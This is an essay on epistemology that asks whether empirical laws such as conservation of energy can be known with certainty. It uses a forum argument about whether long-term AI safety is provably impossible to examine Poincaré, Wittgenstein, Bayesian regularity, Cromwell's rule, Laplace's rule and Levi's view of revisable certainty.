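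The shrunken law, "There is something which remains constant", rules out very little. A sledge on level ground that sped up by itself, gaining 1 metre per second for every 10 metres it travelled, would be a perpetual motion machine, because a rope tied to it could drive a mill indefinitely. Yet its speed in metres per second minus a tenth of its distance in metres would remain constant. If it started at 1 metre per second, it would be moving at 2 after 10 metres and at 5 after 40, and the subtraction would give 1 every time. The shrunken law is certain, but it is compatible with the machine it was supposed to rule out.

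Poincaré writes that "when principles gain in generality and certainty they lose in objectivity". In the book's preface, he warns that a science made up only of conventions would keep its certainty but would not attain its object, and would become powerless. He still holds that conservation of energy has a perfectly clear meaning in each particular case, provided that nobody tries to extend it to the absolute.

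He also explains that turning a law into a principle moves the doubt to another law. Suppose experiments show that two real things stand in some relation, but only approximately. Scientists can define a third, idealised thing that stands in exactly that relation to the first. The exact statement is then true by definition, but a separate, approximate law connects the idealised thing to the second real one, and experiments can still overturn that law. Physicists could likewise always define "energy" so that the total stays constant. If somebody then built a wheel that lit a lamp forever with no identifiable source of power, physicists could say it was drawing on a new form of energy, but the wheel would still work. Landry needs the testable version of the law, because only that version rules out such a wheel.

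A remark by Poincaré bears on the order of Landry's reasoning. He says people hesitate to doubt conservation of energy partly because they would then have to admit the possibility of perpetual motion, which they distrust. So some of their confidence in the law comes from their distrust of perpetual motion machines, rather than only the reverse. This isn't a vicious circle, because the law has plenty of other support. But the long record of failed machines is part of the evidence for the premise, and such a record can support high credence but not prove the law.

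### Wittgenstein's hinges and Friedman's frameworks

Ludwig Wittgenstein helps Ellen more than Kant does, at least against nitpicking. In *On Certainty* (1969), a selection from his last notes, he argues that doubt only makes sense where people hold other things fixed. A chemist who doubts a result does not also doubt that her apparatus exists. He compares such fixed points to the hinges on which a door turns. Some look like ordinary claims about the world, but people use them as rules for testing other claims.

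He considers people who insist that water over a fire will only very probably boil, and that what everyone else calls impossible is strictly speaking just improbable. He asks what difference this makes to their lives, and suspects that they just talk more about certain things than other people do. Ellen's complaint about the phrase "you cannot be 100% certain" is much the same. It is fair to call a doubt idle if it changes nothing that anyone expects, tests or does.

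But Wittgenstein doesn't claim that a hinge is a proof. He compares people's picture of the world to a river bed, partly hard rock and partly sand that the water can move. A claim that serves as a rule at one time may be open to testing at another. He also says that he can rightly rule out being mistaken about his own name without being infallible about it. His position is far from Landry's 100% and closer to the view that a person can be certain of something now and still have reason to give it up later, which the philosopher Isaac Levi later made precise.

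One of Wittgenstein's own examples in *On Certainty* shows the danger of mistaking unsolved engineering problems for a limit set by physics. He treated it as certain that no one had ever been on the moon, which was true when he wrote it. But he also said that the whole system of physics forbade people to believe otherwise, since nobody could say how a traveller would overcome gravity or live without an atmosphere. Physics permitted the journey, and four men walked on the moon in 1969, the year the book was published.

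Friedman probably gives the best version of the idea behind Landry's argument. He starts from a distinction that Hans Reichenbach drew in 1920, after Einstein's theory of relativity had undermined Kant's account. When Kant called a principle a priori, or known independently of experience, he meant both that it was fixed for all time and that it was constitutive, i.e. needed before people can state or test ordinary empirical claims. Reichenbach argued that relativity disproves the permanence of such principles but not their constitutive role.

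Newton's law of gravitation illustrates the constitutive role. It implies that every body accelerates towards every other. But acceleration must be measured relative to something, and no body is at rest to serve as the reference. Newton's laws of motion supply the frame of reference, and without them, Friedman says, the law of gravitation would not make empirical sense. So a physicist cannot treat the laws of motion and the law of gravitation as equally open to refutation by observation. Friedman is arguing against the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that all beliefs, including those of logic, are tested together against experience, and that people are merely more reluctant to give up some than others.

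If conservation of energy were constitutive in this sense, a Bayesian who treated it as one more hypothesis with a very high credence would be missing something about how physicists use it. That would count in Landry's favour, but it wouldn't show that the law is permanent. Friedman's constitutive principles change in scientific revolutions, and his main examples are principles that did change. Newton's laws of motion, once treated as universal, are now treated as an approximation that works well at speeds far below that of light.

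It is also unclear whether conservation of energy qualifies. Friedman's argument covers the mathematics and laws of motion that physicists need to state a theory of gravitation, and energy would need a similar argument. *A Fourfold Classification of Scientific Principles* criticises him for applying the single label "constitutive" to different kinds of presupposition. If that criticism is right, showing that physicists presuppose a law would not establish what kind of presupposition it is or how firmly they should hold it.

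### The consistency argument

Ellen's remaining argument doesn't depend on conservation of energy. He told Christiano that if the mere possibility of error means nobody can know that long-term AI safety is impossible, then "that interpretation cuts both ways". By the same reasoning, nobody can know that any method would keep self-modifying machinery from causing human extinction over thousands of years.

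Ellen thought the forum was applying a double standard. Christiano had once written that it "feels" to him as though it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment, however the empirical facts turn out. Ellen said readers accept a sentence like that at face value but are immediately suspicious of the claim that safety is impossible. Another user had already described Christiano's criticism as an isolated demand for rigour. *The Control Problem* makes a similar point with a 2021 quotation from Yampolskiy, who says that no one has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem may be solvable even in principle.

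The argument does show that "you can't be 100% certain" is not enough to reject a particular empirical claim, because it is true of all of them. A critic who rejects Landry's conclusion for that reason alone would also have to reject every promise of safe AI. The critic needs a further objection, such as a doubtful premise or a missing step. Christiano had several, including that the essay alludes to limits without explaining them and that its reasons for worrying about AI would apply equally to having a child.

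It establishes less than Ellen seems to want, however. If nobody may be certain either way, everyone's credence that safety is impossible must lie somewhere between 0 and 1. Both 0.000001 and 0.999999 meet that condition, and Ellen's demand for consistency gives nobody a reason to move from one towards the other. It also doesn't show that Christiano contradicts himself, because "it feels to me like it should be possible" is not a claim of certainty. It is fair to ask what evidence supports that feeling, but Landry has to provide evidence too.

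Someone who promises safety says that a certain design will never lead to human extinction, while Ellen and Landry say that every design eventually will. These claims also aren't exact opposites, because some designs might be ones that would probably be safe though nobody could guarantee it. That possibility remains open if the promise of safety fails for lack of proof. Ellen writes that it is much easier to prove that human survival is the one outcome excluded than to prove that humans will survive. But an exclusion proof also has to cover every path that the machine and the world might take, for every design that anyone could build.

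Ellen then says that the people who want to build the machinery should bear the burden of proof. That may well be right, but it concerns how people should act under uncertainty and doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

He writes that those builders would have to be "pretty close" to knowing that the machinery will stay safe, or be able to guarantee it above some statistical threshold. This is a sensible standard, and it doesn't require 100% certainty. If consistency matters, Landry's conclusion should face the same standard, and he could meet it without claiming to be 100% certain.

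## The Bayesian view: no empirical claim reaches certainty

Christiano hardly needed to explain on LessWrong why he called certainty about perpetual motion an exaggeration, because many of his readers there had learned from Yudkowsky that a credence of exactly 1 is a mistake. Yudkowsky argued this in two short essays in early 2008, *Infinite Certainty* and *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. Statisticians and philosophers had defended similar rules decades earlier. They have also found problems with those rules. Yudkowsky's slogan fails because of some of these problems, but his view of empirical claims mostly holds up.

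### What a credence commits a person to

Like Landry's critics, Yudkowsky distinguishes between whether a claim is true and how certain anyone is of it. He grants that perhaps no particle has ever exceeded the speed of light, but treats absolute confidence in that limit as a separate matter.

People are well calibrated if the claims to which they give a credence of 0.99 turn out true 99 times in 100. Yudkowsky argues that someone who gives a claim a credence of 0.9999 is therefore in effect saying that they could make 10,000 independent statements, each as secure as that claim, and be wrong about once. A credence of 0.999999 corresponds to a million statements, which he calculates would take about a year to say, at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. He says a trillion statements would take a hundred lifetimes, but at the same pace they would take about 950,000 years.

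He doubts that people could reach 99.99% confidence even for "53 is a prime number", and mentions a story that de Blanc (2008) tells in his own post, *Infinite Certainty*, by reproducing an online chat from 2006. The other person in the chat was 100% sure that 7 is prime and agreed to pay $100 if it wasn't. He took the same bet on larger numbers and correctly refused it for 27, 33, 39 and 49, but then accepted it for 51, which is 3 × 17.

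A LessWrong post titled *You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* replies that anyone can check 53 by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. This seems right, since the man who lost $100 had stopped checking, and his carelessness is weak evidence about someone who does the divisions. The story is good evidence that people who say "100%" are often less reliable than they think, but it sets no upper limit on how confident a careful person may be. To be calibrated, however, someone with a credence of 1 would have to be able to make such statements forever without a single error, and nobody has a record that could support that.

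### Evidence on a logarithmic scale

Yudkowsky's second essay has a better argument, which depends on how people measure evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as an extension of logic, recommended the following scale in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook:

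evidence in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

On this scale Bayes' rule becomes

new evidence = old evidence + 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Jaynes gives the example of eleven machines that make widgets. For ten of them, one widget in six is defective, and for the eleventh, one in three. An inspector draws widgets from an unlabelled box that came from one of the machines. The odds that it came from the eleventh machine start at 1 to 10, or −10 decibels. Each defective widget doubles the odds, which adds 3 decibels, and each good one subtracts about 1. After four defective widgets in a row, the odds are 1.6 to 1, or about +2 decibels.

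Jaynes chose the scale because the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 meant little to him, whereas the difference between 30 and 40 decibels was clear. Some people count in bits instead, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. The two units compare as follows:

| Decibels | Bits | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 10 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
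| 60 | 20 | 1 million to 1 | 0.999999 |
| 120 | 40 | 1 trillion to 1 | 0.999999999999 |

Yudkowsky points out that the distance between two credences on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Going from 0.502 to 0.503 takes less than 0.02 decibels. Going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels, though the change in probability is much smaller. A credence of 1 is infinitely far away, so reaching it would take infinitely strong evidence.

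Suppose a physicist starts with even odds on a law and then sees 40 test results, each twice as likely if the law holds as if it doesn't. Each result doubles the odds, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online guide to mathematics, describes as one bit of evidence. After 40 results the odds are 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about 1.1 trillion to 1, and after another 40 they are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1. The odds remain finite after any finite number of doublings. This calculation also assumes the favourable case in which the results are independent, and tests that share a source of error add less.

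A single observation could raise the physicist's probability for the law to 1 only if its likelihood ratio were infinite, meaning that the result would be strictly impossible if the law were false. But she would already have to be certain that no faulty instrument, misreading or unknown effect could have produced the result, and she would have to justify that certainty too. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes more generally that a person who does not begin infinitely certain of a fact will not become so after finitely many ordinary observations.

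### Cromwell's rule

A person might start with a credence of 1 in a law. Since that means odds of 1 to 0, no ordinary evidence could lower it, however well the law's failure would explain that evidence. For the same reason, no such evidence could raise a credence of 0.

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought it unreasonably rigid to hold a belief that no evidence could change. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he proposed an extra requirement, which he called Cromwell's rule, that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should get probability 0. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*). Lindley's best-known illustration is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He advises giving it a small probability, perhaps one in a million,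 because otherwise "an army of astronauts returning with samples" of the cheese would make no difference (quoted in Statistics How To, *Cromwell's Rule*).

If a wheel lights a lamp for a year in a sealed laboratory, a physicist with a credence of 0.999999999 in conservation of energy will suspect a hidden battery, and she'll almost certainly be right. But if dozens of laboratories trying to disprove the result build their own wheels from published plans and all the lamps stay lit, the evidence can eventually outweigh her initial confidence. No evidence can lower a credence of exactly 1, so a colleague who started there would have to believe in a larger fraud with each new success.

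Lindley also describes a scientist who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, he still considers a zero and a one equally likely to come next. His probabilities are consistent, but any colleague would call him unscientific. If he allowed for a biased coin, he would still be unable to recognise a strictly alternating sequence. Lindley says a scientist may work with a simple model while its probability is near 1, but should be ready to drop it if unexpected data suggest that it was less probable than she had thought. An engineer can therefore use conservation of energy every day without mentioning doubt.

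Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out a gap in the argument from stubbornness. The proof that a credence of 0 never moves defines P(*A* | *B*) as P(*A* and *B*) ÷ P(*B*), which is undefined when P(*B*) is 0. Under other definitions that cover this case, a person can abandon a credence of 0 after learning something that also had a credence of 0. This is correct, but it does little to help someone who is certain of conservation of energy. The sight of an apparently working perpetual motion machine has a credence above 0, since a clever fraud could produce it. The original proof therefore applies, and the person remains certain after seeing the machine.

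### A bet that can only lose

In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny defended a similar rule by asking which bets a person would accept. Bayesians often assume that someone with a credence of *p* in a claim regards *p* dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. People whose credences break the rules of probability will then accept some set of bets that loses them money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Shimony and Kemeny wanted people to also avoid bets that might lose and cannot win. Rudolf Carnap named this standard strict coherence.

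A credence of 1 in conservation of energy seems to violate strict coherence. Someone with that credence would regard one dollar as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if energy is conserved. If the law holds, she gets her dollar back, and if it fails, she loses the dollar, so she can lose but can't gain. She should be equally willing to bet her house, since the size of the stake makes no difference. Strict coherence therefore seems to require regularity, the rule that every claim that could be true gets a credence above 0, and so every claim that could be false gets a credence below 1.

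Easwaran replies that the expected gain from this bet is exactly zero, and that she need not consider such a bet fair. Suppose she only has to accept bets whose price is strictly better than her credence implies. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works, because a bookmaker can improve each price slightly and still guarantee her a loss. The argument for regularity fails, because she can turn down an evenly priced bet that offers only a chance of losing. This seems a good reply, though a credence of 1 may still be a mistake.

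In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang finds a different problem. "I exist" could have been false, so regularity as Shimony understood it would forbid giving it a credence of 1, even though nobody can bet on it and lose. Tang suggests a narrower rule. Roughly, people may give a claim a credence of 1 only if they can tell, without relying on experience, that they could not do so and be wrong. One's own existence may pass this test, but "no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE" and "water is H₂O" do not. Conservation of energy should fail it too, since somebody could give the law a credence of 1 in a world where it was false, so Tang's rule does not help Landry.

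### Laws that bind without being certain

Landry suspected that anyone who refuses to say "100%" is allowing for the possibility that an inventor could build a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky's posts on thermodynamics from late February 2008 show that a person can refuse to say "100%" and still reject such machines as firmly as any physicist.

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, Yudkowsky observes that, according to modern physics, particles conserve energy in every interaction. However many interactions take place inside a machine, the changes in total energy therefore add up to zero. This gives a fully general proof that any perpetual motion machine of the first kind needs at least one wheel that breaks the laws of physics, which he says is why the US Patent Office rejects such designs summarily. Ellen's proof is of the same kind, but Yudkowsky writes that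 the wheel must violate "(our standard model of) the laws of physics". His credence stays below 1 because, as the words in brackets acknowledge, that model could be wrong.

He derives the second law from Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics. In his simplified version, two different starting states never lead to the same end state. Suppose a system *Y* could be in any of four states, and a system *X* is known to be in one particular state. A refrigerator can bring *Y* into a single known state, but only if *X* could then be in any of four, so the uncertainty about *Y* moves to *X*. A machine that turned warm water into electricity and ice cubes, without adding uncertainty about anything else, would have to send many starting states to a few end states, which the theorem rules out.

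The theorem still leaves a tiny chance that a particular glass of warm water is in one of the rare states that lead to ice. The second law is therefore open to doubt both because physicists may be wrong about the underlying mechanics and because, even if they are right, the mechanics allows rare exceptions. If 100 gas molecules move about a box independently, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A glass of water has roughly 10²⁵ molecules, so the chance of a comparable event there is far smaller.

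Yudkowsky does not treat these chances as a reason for hope. In *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, he says he doesn't know with certainty that boiling water will burn a hand, but that it is "mandatory" to expect it to. He recalls an acquaintance who believed that a system of wheels and gears would produce thrust without pushing against anything, and who had a spreadsheet meant to prove it. Classical mechanics conserves momentum, so a spreadsheet that follows classical mechanics correctly must show no thrust. Yudkowsky concluded, without seeing the spreadsheet, that the machine had become complicated enough for its inventor to make a mistake. Ellen would presumably have rejected it just as quickly.

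### Tautologies and evidence

The title *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* is false as a statement about standard mathematics. The axioms of probability require every tautology, such as "energy is conserved or it isn't", to have probability 1 whatever the evidence, and every contradiction, such as "energy is conserved and it isn't", to have probability 0. Yudkowsky knows this but proposes dropping both numbers anyway, and he admits that mathematicians would then have to find new derivations for theorems that assume the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1. He points out that a real die might land on its edge or be struck by a meteor, so even "some number from 1 to 6 will come up" is uncertain. He is right about the die, but "some number from 1 to 6 will come up, or it won't" is a tautology and stays true even in those cases.

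Lindley's version avoids the problem by exempting logic from Cromwell's rule, along with calculations such as finding the millionth digit of π. People can make mistakes in logic, as the man who bet on 51 did, and Yudkowsky is right that someone could misremember a proof, but the axioms describe an ideal reasoner who does neither. A Bayesian can therefore give tautologies a probability of 1 and still apply the rule to empirical claims, which is all Christiano needed.

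A more awkward problem is that the usual method of updating violates regularity from the first observation. After observing *E*, a Bayesian replaces the old credence in each claim *A* with P(*A* | *E*), so the credence in *E* itself becomes P(*E* | *E*) = 1. Yet *E* is an empirical claim, such as "the meter read zero", and the observer could have misread the meter.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for evidence that is itself uncertain. If an observation raises someone's credence in *E* to *q*, without making it certain, the new credence in *A* is

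P(*A* | *E*) × *q* + P(*A* | not *E*) × (1 − *q*)

The inspector gave odds of 9 to 1 that a wheel hid a battery and not a spring. Seeing the wheel still turning after a day would raise her credence in the battery to 0.97, and seeing it stopped would lower it to 0.69. If she looks in poor light and is only 95% sure that it is turning, Jeffrey's rule gives a credence of 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.05, or about 0.96. Neither her credence in what she saw nor her credence in the battery has reached 1. Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine the 95%, so she has to supply it by judgment.

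Some Bayesians keep the ordinary method and say that the evidence becomes certain for the person who learns it. Easwaran notes that this is compatible with regularity if "could be false" means "is not ruled out by what this person is certain of". But a critic who takes this view accepts that an empirical claim can have a credence of 1, and so needs another reason to deny that conservation of energy can. Jeffrey's rule fits better with what rationalists usually say, which is that no empirical claim reaches certainty.

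### Possible events with probability 0

Regularity is also hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. Easwaran imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and asks how likely its exact centre is to hit the vertical line down the middle. The probability of hitting a strip around the line that is one hundredth as wide as the board is 1/100, and the probability of hitting the line can't be higher, since the line lies inside the strip. The same argument works for a strip of any width, however narrow. So the probability of hitting the line is smaller than every positive real number, and the only real number left for it is 0, even though the dart could hit the line. A fair coin flipped forever raises the same problem, since it could land heads every time, but the probability of that is at most 1/2ⁿ for every *n*.

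David Lewis and Brian Skyrms suggested giving such events infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Timothy Williamson objects using an endless series of fair coin flips. Let *x* be the probability that every flip lands heads. The first flip lands heads with probability one half, so *x* is half the probability that all the later flips land heads. But the later flips are also an endless series of fair flips, so the probability that they all land heads should also be *x*. Then *x* = *x*/2, and only 0 satisfies that equation. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that merely rotating or shifting a set of outcomes can change its regular probability, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

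In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek proves that every assignment of probabilities leaves uncountably many genuine possibilities with 0, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value at all. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, he rejects regularity as a rule of rationality. Easwaran prefers to keep probabilities as real numbers and let some possible events have probability 0. He says a person's state of mind includes a list of what they regard as possible as well as these numbers. The dart hitting the line can therefore have the same probability as a contradiction and still count as more likely, because the hit is on the list and the contradiction is not.

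Easwaran's solution may have its own drawbacks. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that at least one of four claims must be false: that credences are ordinary real numbers; that comparisons of confidence depend only on credences and on relations between sets of outcomes; that certain differences in conditional credence carry over to confidence; and that reasonable people could rank the outcomes of a lottery over all the whole numbers in two particular ways. Pruss (2021), however, argues in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that endless coin flips and perfect spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and that in the cases that do, scientists can choose ordinary probabilities that preserve "enough" regularity.

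These results show that nobody can apply regularity to every conceivable claim using ordinary numbers, but they don't show that a physical law may have a credence of 1. If anything, the danger is that it will have a credence of 0. Suppose a physicist spreads her credence smoothly over the possible values for the fraction of a system's energy that vanishes each year. Exact conservation is the single point at zero, like the line on the dartboard, so it gets a credence of 0.

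### How likely is a universal law?

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for learning from repeated experience has the same defect. Suppose inventors have built *n* perpetual motion machines and every one has failed. Laplace's method treats the chance that such a machine fails as an unknown number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, the probability that the next machine also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the probability that the next *N* all fail is

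(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *N* + 1)

After 1,000 recorded failures, the probability that the next machine will fail is 0.999. The probability that the next 1,000 will all fail is about one half, and for the next million it is 0.001. The probability that the next *N* machines will all fail tends to 0 as *N* grows, so the claim that every such machine will fail has a probability of 0, however long the record is.

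*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated in the nineteenth century that after 100 favourable cases the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being favourable. De Morgan called such figures minima, because people also know from wide experience that nature tends to follow uniform laws. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained that the result did not match his state of belief "or anybody else's".

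In the simplest case, Carnap's system of inductive logic gives the same formula as Laplace's. In an infinite universe, it gives every law of this kind a probability of 0 on any finite evidence. Carnap accepted this result and thought it mattered less than it seems. When an engineer calls a law very reliable, she means that her bridge won't be an exception, or perhaps that no bridge in the next thousand years will be, rather than that the law holds throughout space and time. Carnap could give predictions of that kind a high probability. His answer would satisfy a patent examiner judging a single application, but Landry and Christiano were discussing every machine that anyone could ever build.

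Karl Popper argued on more general grounds that a universal law has probability 0. In Langtry's account of the argument, a universal law implies that each of infinitely many instances holds. If the instances are independent and each has the same probability *p*, the first *n* all hold with probability *p*ⁿ, which tends to 0 as *n* grows unless *p* is exactly 1. With *p* = 0.99, the probability that the first 1,000 instances all hold is about 0.00004.

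The weak step in Popper's argument is the assumption that instances are independent. If they were, 1,000 failed machines would be no evidence about the next one, and people could not learn from experience. Langtry remarks that one might have expected Popper to question this premise when he saw where it led. *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* also challenges two of the three assumptions behind Popper's main argument. Popper's conclusion also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, since no evidence could raise a law's probability from 0.

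Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys had already offered a way out in 1921. They were responding to C. D. Broad, who had shown in 1918 that on Laplace's assumptions a general law becomes probable only after people have examined nearly everything it covers. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts, they proposed giving the law itself a positive probability from the outset. Suppose it starts at one half, and the other half goes to Laplace's spread of unknown chances. If the law is true, *n* favourable cases in a row have a probability of 1. If it is false, their average probability is 1/(*n* + 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore *n* + 1, and the credence in the law rises to

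(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's formula, now applied to the whole law and not just to the next case. After 1,000 failed machines, the credence that all such machines fail is 0.999. Wagenmakers and colleagues compare the two approaches for someone who has seen 10 favourable cases and wants to predict the next 11. The probability that all 11 will be favourable is one half under Laplace's assumptions and 23/24 under the revised ones.

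Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, correctly objects that the starting probability is arbitrary and that nobody can infer it from the data. This choice can matter. If the law starts at one in a million, 1,000 favourable cases raise its probability only to about one in a thousand. A Bayesian who is confident of conservation of energy must therefore have favoured exact conservation to some degree before seeing any evidence. Landry could fairly point out that this resembles his view that the law has a special status. But that status only raises the starting probability, and for any finite *n* the formula still gives a number below 1.

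Lee (2020), in *Resolving the induction problem*, disputes even that and claims that induction can rationally give people complete confidence in a scientific proposition. Lee replaces probability with a measure called confidence. As Costa describes it, confidence that the sun will rise forever is 1 as long as it has risen every day so far, and drops to 0 the first time it doesn't. Costa replies that this is a rule for when to accept a claim, not a measure of how far the evidence supports it. The formula supports Costa's reply, since it gives the same complete confidence after one sunrise as after a million.

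## A third view: certainty that can be revised

Landry and his Bayesian critics seem to assume that anyone completely certain of a law has ruled out ever changing their mind about it. Landry welcomes this for conservation of energy, while Bayesians treat it as a reason to avoid a credence of 1. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, disagreed. He thought people could be absolutely certain of a claim and later find good reason to give it up.

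### Certain now, open to change later

*Infallibility and Incorrigibility* (Hansson, 2010) defines two terms that Levi's position depends on. Someone who treats a claim as infallible gives it maximum certainty now, so that nothing inconsistent with it counts as a serious possibility. Someone who treats it as incorrigible holds that no future evidence will change their mind. Levi thought people were entitled to treat many claims about the world as infallible, but not as incorrigible. The word "infallible" is misleading here, because someone can treat a claim as infallible and be wrong.

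A serious possibility, in Levi's sense, is anything consistent with what a person fully believes. Boyd repeats Levi's example of a tossed coin in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*. Logic allows the coin to fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but someone who knows how coins behave will divide all her credence between heads and tails. For Levi, a person's full beliefs determine which possibilities are still open, and her credences are how likely she thinks each one is.

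Isaac Levi was a fallibilist in the 1960s but had changed his mind by 1971 (Olsson 2006, *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*). He took from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the idea that doubt needs a positive reason, such as a surprising observation, and that the mere logical possibility of error is not such a reason. People therefore don't have to justify to themselves what they already believe, only changes to it.

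Peirce also warned against claiming absolute certainty about matters of fact, since many theories once taken for absolute truth had turned out false. Levi replied that this argument undermines itself, because anyone who says past scientists were wrong relies on present beliefs being right. But relying on a belief doesn't seem to require being certain of it. A historian who is 99% sure that each of 20 old theories was false can be nearly certain that most of them were, without being certain of anything she currently believes. Misak (2022) argues in *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry* that the two philosophers nonetheless agree on the fundamentals.

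On Levi's view, a physicist may say, "A perpetual motion machine is impossible, I am certain of it, and I may one day have reason to change my mind." But she speaks only for herself, whereas Landry addresses his "100% possible to know" to everyone. Olsson points out that people may have to justify to others a belief that they needn't justify to themselves. Levi recommends that people who disagree retreat to what they both accept if they want to investigate together without begging the question. Landry and Christiano could start from ordinary physics, but Landry would have to suspend his conclusion about AI while they examined it.

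### How a settled belief is given up

Conditioning on new evidence can't lower a credence of 1, so Levi needs another way for beliefs to change. He calls it contraction, which means removing a claim from one's full beliefs without adding a new one. Adding a claim is called expansion. Gava's *Isaac Levi, Pragmatism and Inquiry* explains how the two work together.

Suppose a physicist fully believes that energy is conserved and also has a routine of believing what reliable instruments show. The instruments then show that a sealed wheel has lit a lamp for a year with no source of power. Following her routine, she adds this report to her beliefs, which now contradict each other and are useless as a guide. She can drop the report, drop the law, or suspend judgment about both. Levi's criterion is to lose as little valuable information as possible, and to suspend judgment if dropping either would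 lose equally valuable information.

With one wheel the choice is easy, because she gives up almost nothing by admitting that somebody missed a battery, while conservation of energy helps to explain engines, chemical reactions and stars. But if 30 laboratories have built the wheel and checked it with different instruments, rejecting their reports could mean rejecting methods of measurement used throughout physics. She may then have to give up about as much either way, so she suspends judgment.

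She now needs a new credence in the law to replace her old credence of 1. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, Levi (2007) derives it from her confirmational commitment, a rule that assigns credences for every state of full belief she might be in, including states where she believes less than she does now. Suppose her rule gives odds of a million to 1 in favor of the law when she has neither settled whether it holds nor heard about the wheels. If the 30 reports are independent, and each is twice as likely if the law fails, they multiply the odds against the law by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, which makes the odds about 1,070 to 1 against it.

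When she gives up only the law, the old and new credences in any other claim *x* are related by

P_old(*x*) = P_new(*x* | the law holds)

Levi (2005) calls this inverse conditionalization in *Degrees of Belief*, because conditioning on the law again would restore the old credences. The equation holds whether the physicist's new credence in the law is 0.999 or 0.001, so her old credences cannot determine the new one, and she has to get it from her rule. If she later comes to believe the law is false, she will have removed one belief and then added another. Schulte says this procedure is known as the Levi identity.

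Olsson pointed out a problem with this account. A person with contradictory beliefs can't reason her way out of the contradiction, since she would have to reason from those beliefs. Levi conceded the point, but answered in *Contracting From Epistemic Hell is Routine* (2003) that she can choose a routine in advance, while her beliefs are still consistent. The physicist, for example, could write down today what she will do if her instruments ever contradict conservation of energy.

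A Bayesian may suspect that the odds of a million to 1 were the physicist's real credence all along, and that she was never literally certain. Gava remarks that many fallibilists might claim to hold Levi's position already, under another name. But the difference between certainty and very high credence can affect what people do. If the physicist is certain in Levi's sense, she should be willing to stake anything on the law, and she has no reason to test it again.

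### Do the two halves fit together?

Someone who is certain that a law is true must think that by giving it up she would lose a truth and perhaps later replace it with a falsehood. It is hard to see why she would choose to do that. Levi himself raised this problem against Peirce, who thought that inquiry aims at the complete truth. People with that aim would only add beliefs, because they might never regain a belief they gave up.

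As Olsson explains, Levi's solution was that inquirers should try to avoid error only at the next step. Suspending judgment is safe because it adds no false belief at that step. But inquirers may look further ahead for valuable information, and give up a belief now to make room for a better theory later.

Levi gives the physicist who is certain of conservation a reason not to adopt a theory that denies it at the next step, but no reason to avoid a path that leads to that theory in two steps. This asymmetry is hard to defend, because her certainty means she must regard any such later theory as false, however informative it is. The same problem arises if she cares about the accuracy of her credences, since anyone certain that a claim is true must expect a lower credence in it to be less accurate.

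The routine written in advance does better at first, because faulty instruments could give her contradictory beliefs even if the law is true. But if she is certain of the law while writing the routine, she should write it to always discard the reports. A routine that sometimes drops the law makes sense only if she already takes seriously that the law may be false, and that looks very much like a credence below 1.

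Another objection is about how people become certain. Yudkowsky argued that a credence of 1 would take infinitely strong evidence. Levi instead lets people decide to move from a high credence to full belief when the value of having an answer outweighs the risk of error. A review of *Knowledge and Inquiry*, a collection of essays on Levi that Olsson edited, shows how someone who does this can lose money. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis sells a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true. She then accepts the hypothesis because it would be informative, and buys the ticket back for $1, losing $0.20 without having learned anything.

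For a law with a credence of 0.999999, the loss on a ticket that pays a million dollars would be only $1. The objection still holds, because wanting an answer is no evidence that it's true. The review also objects that people are absolutely certain of very few things, so most of their beliefs wouldn't count as beliefs in Levi's sense. Hansson proposed that people treat their current beliefs as sufficiently certain instead. Levi resisted this because he saw no point in belief that fell short of absolute certainty. Hansson's proposal seems enough for anyone who wants to dismiss perpetual motion machines without further argument.

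### Iraq's weapons

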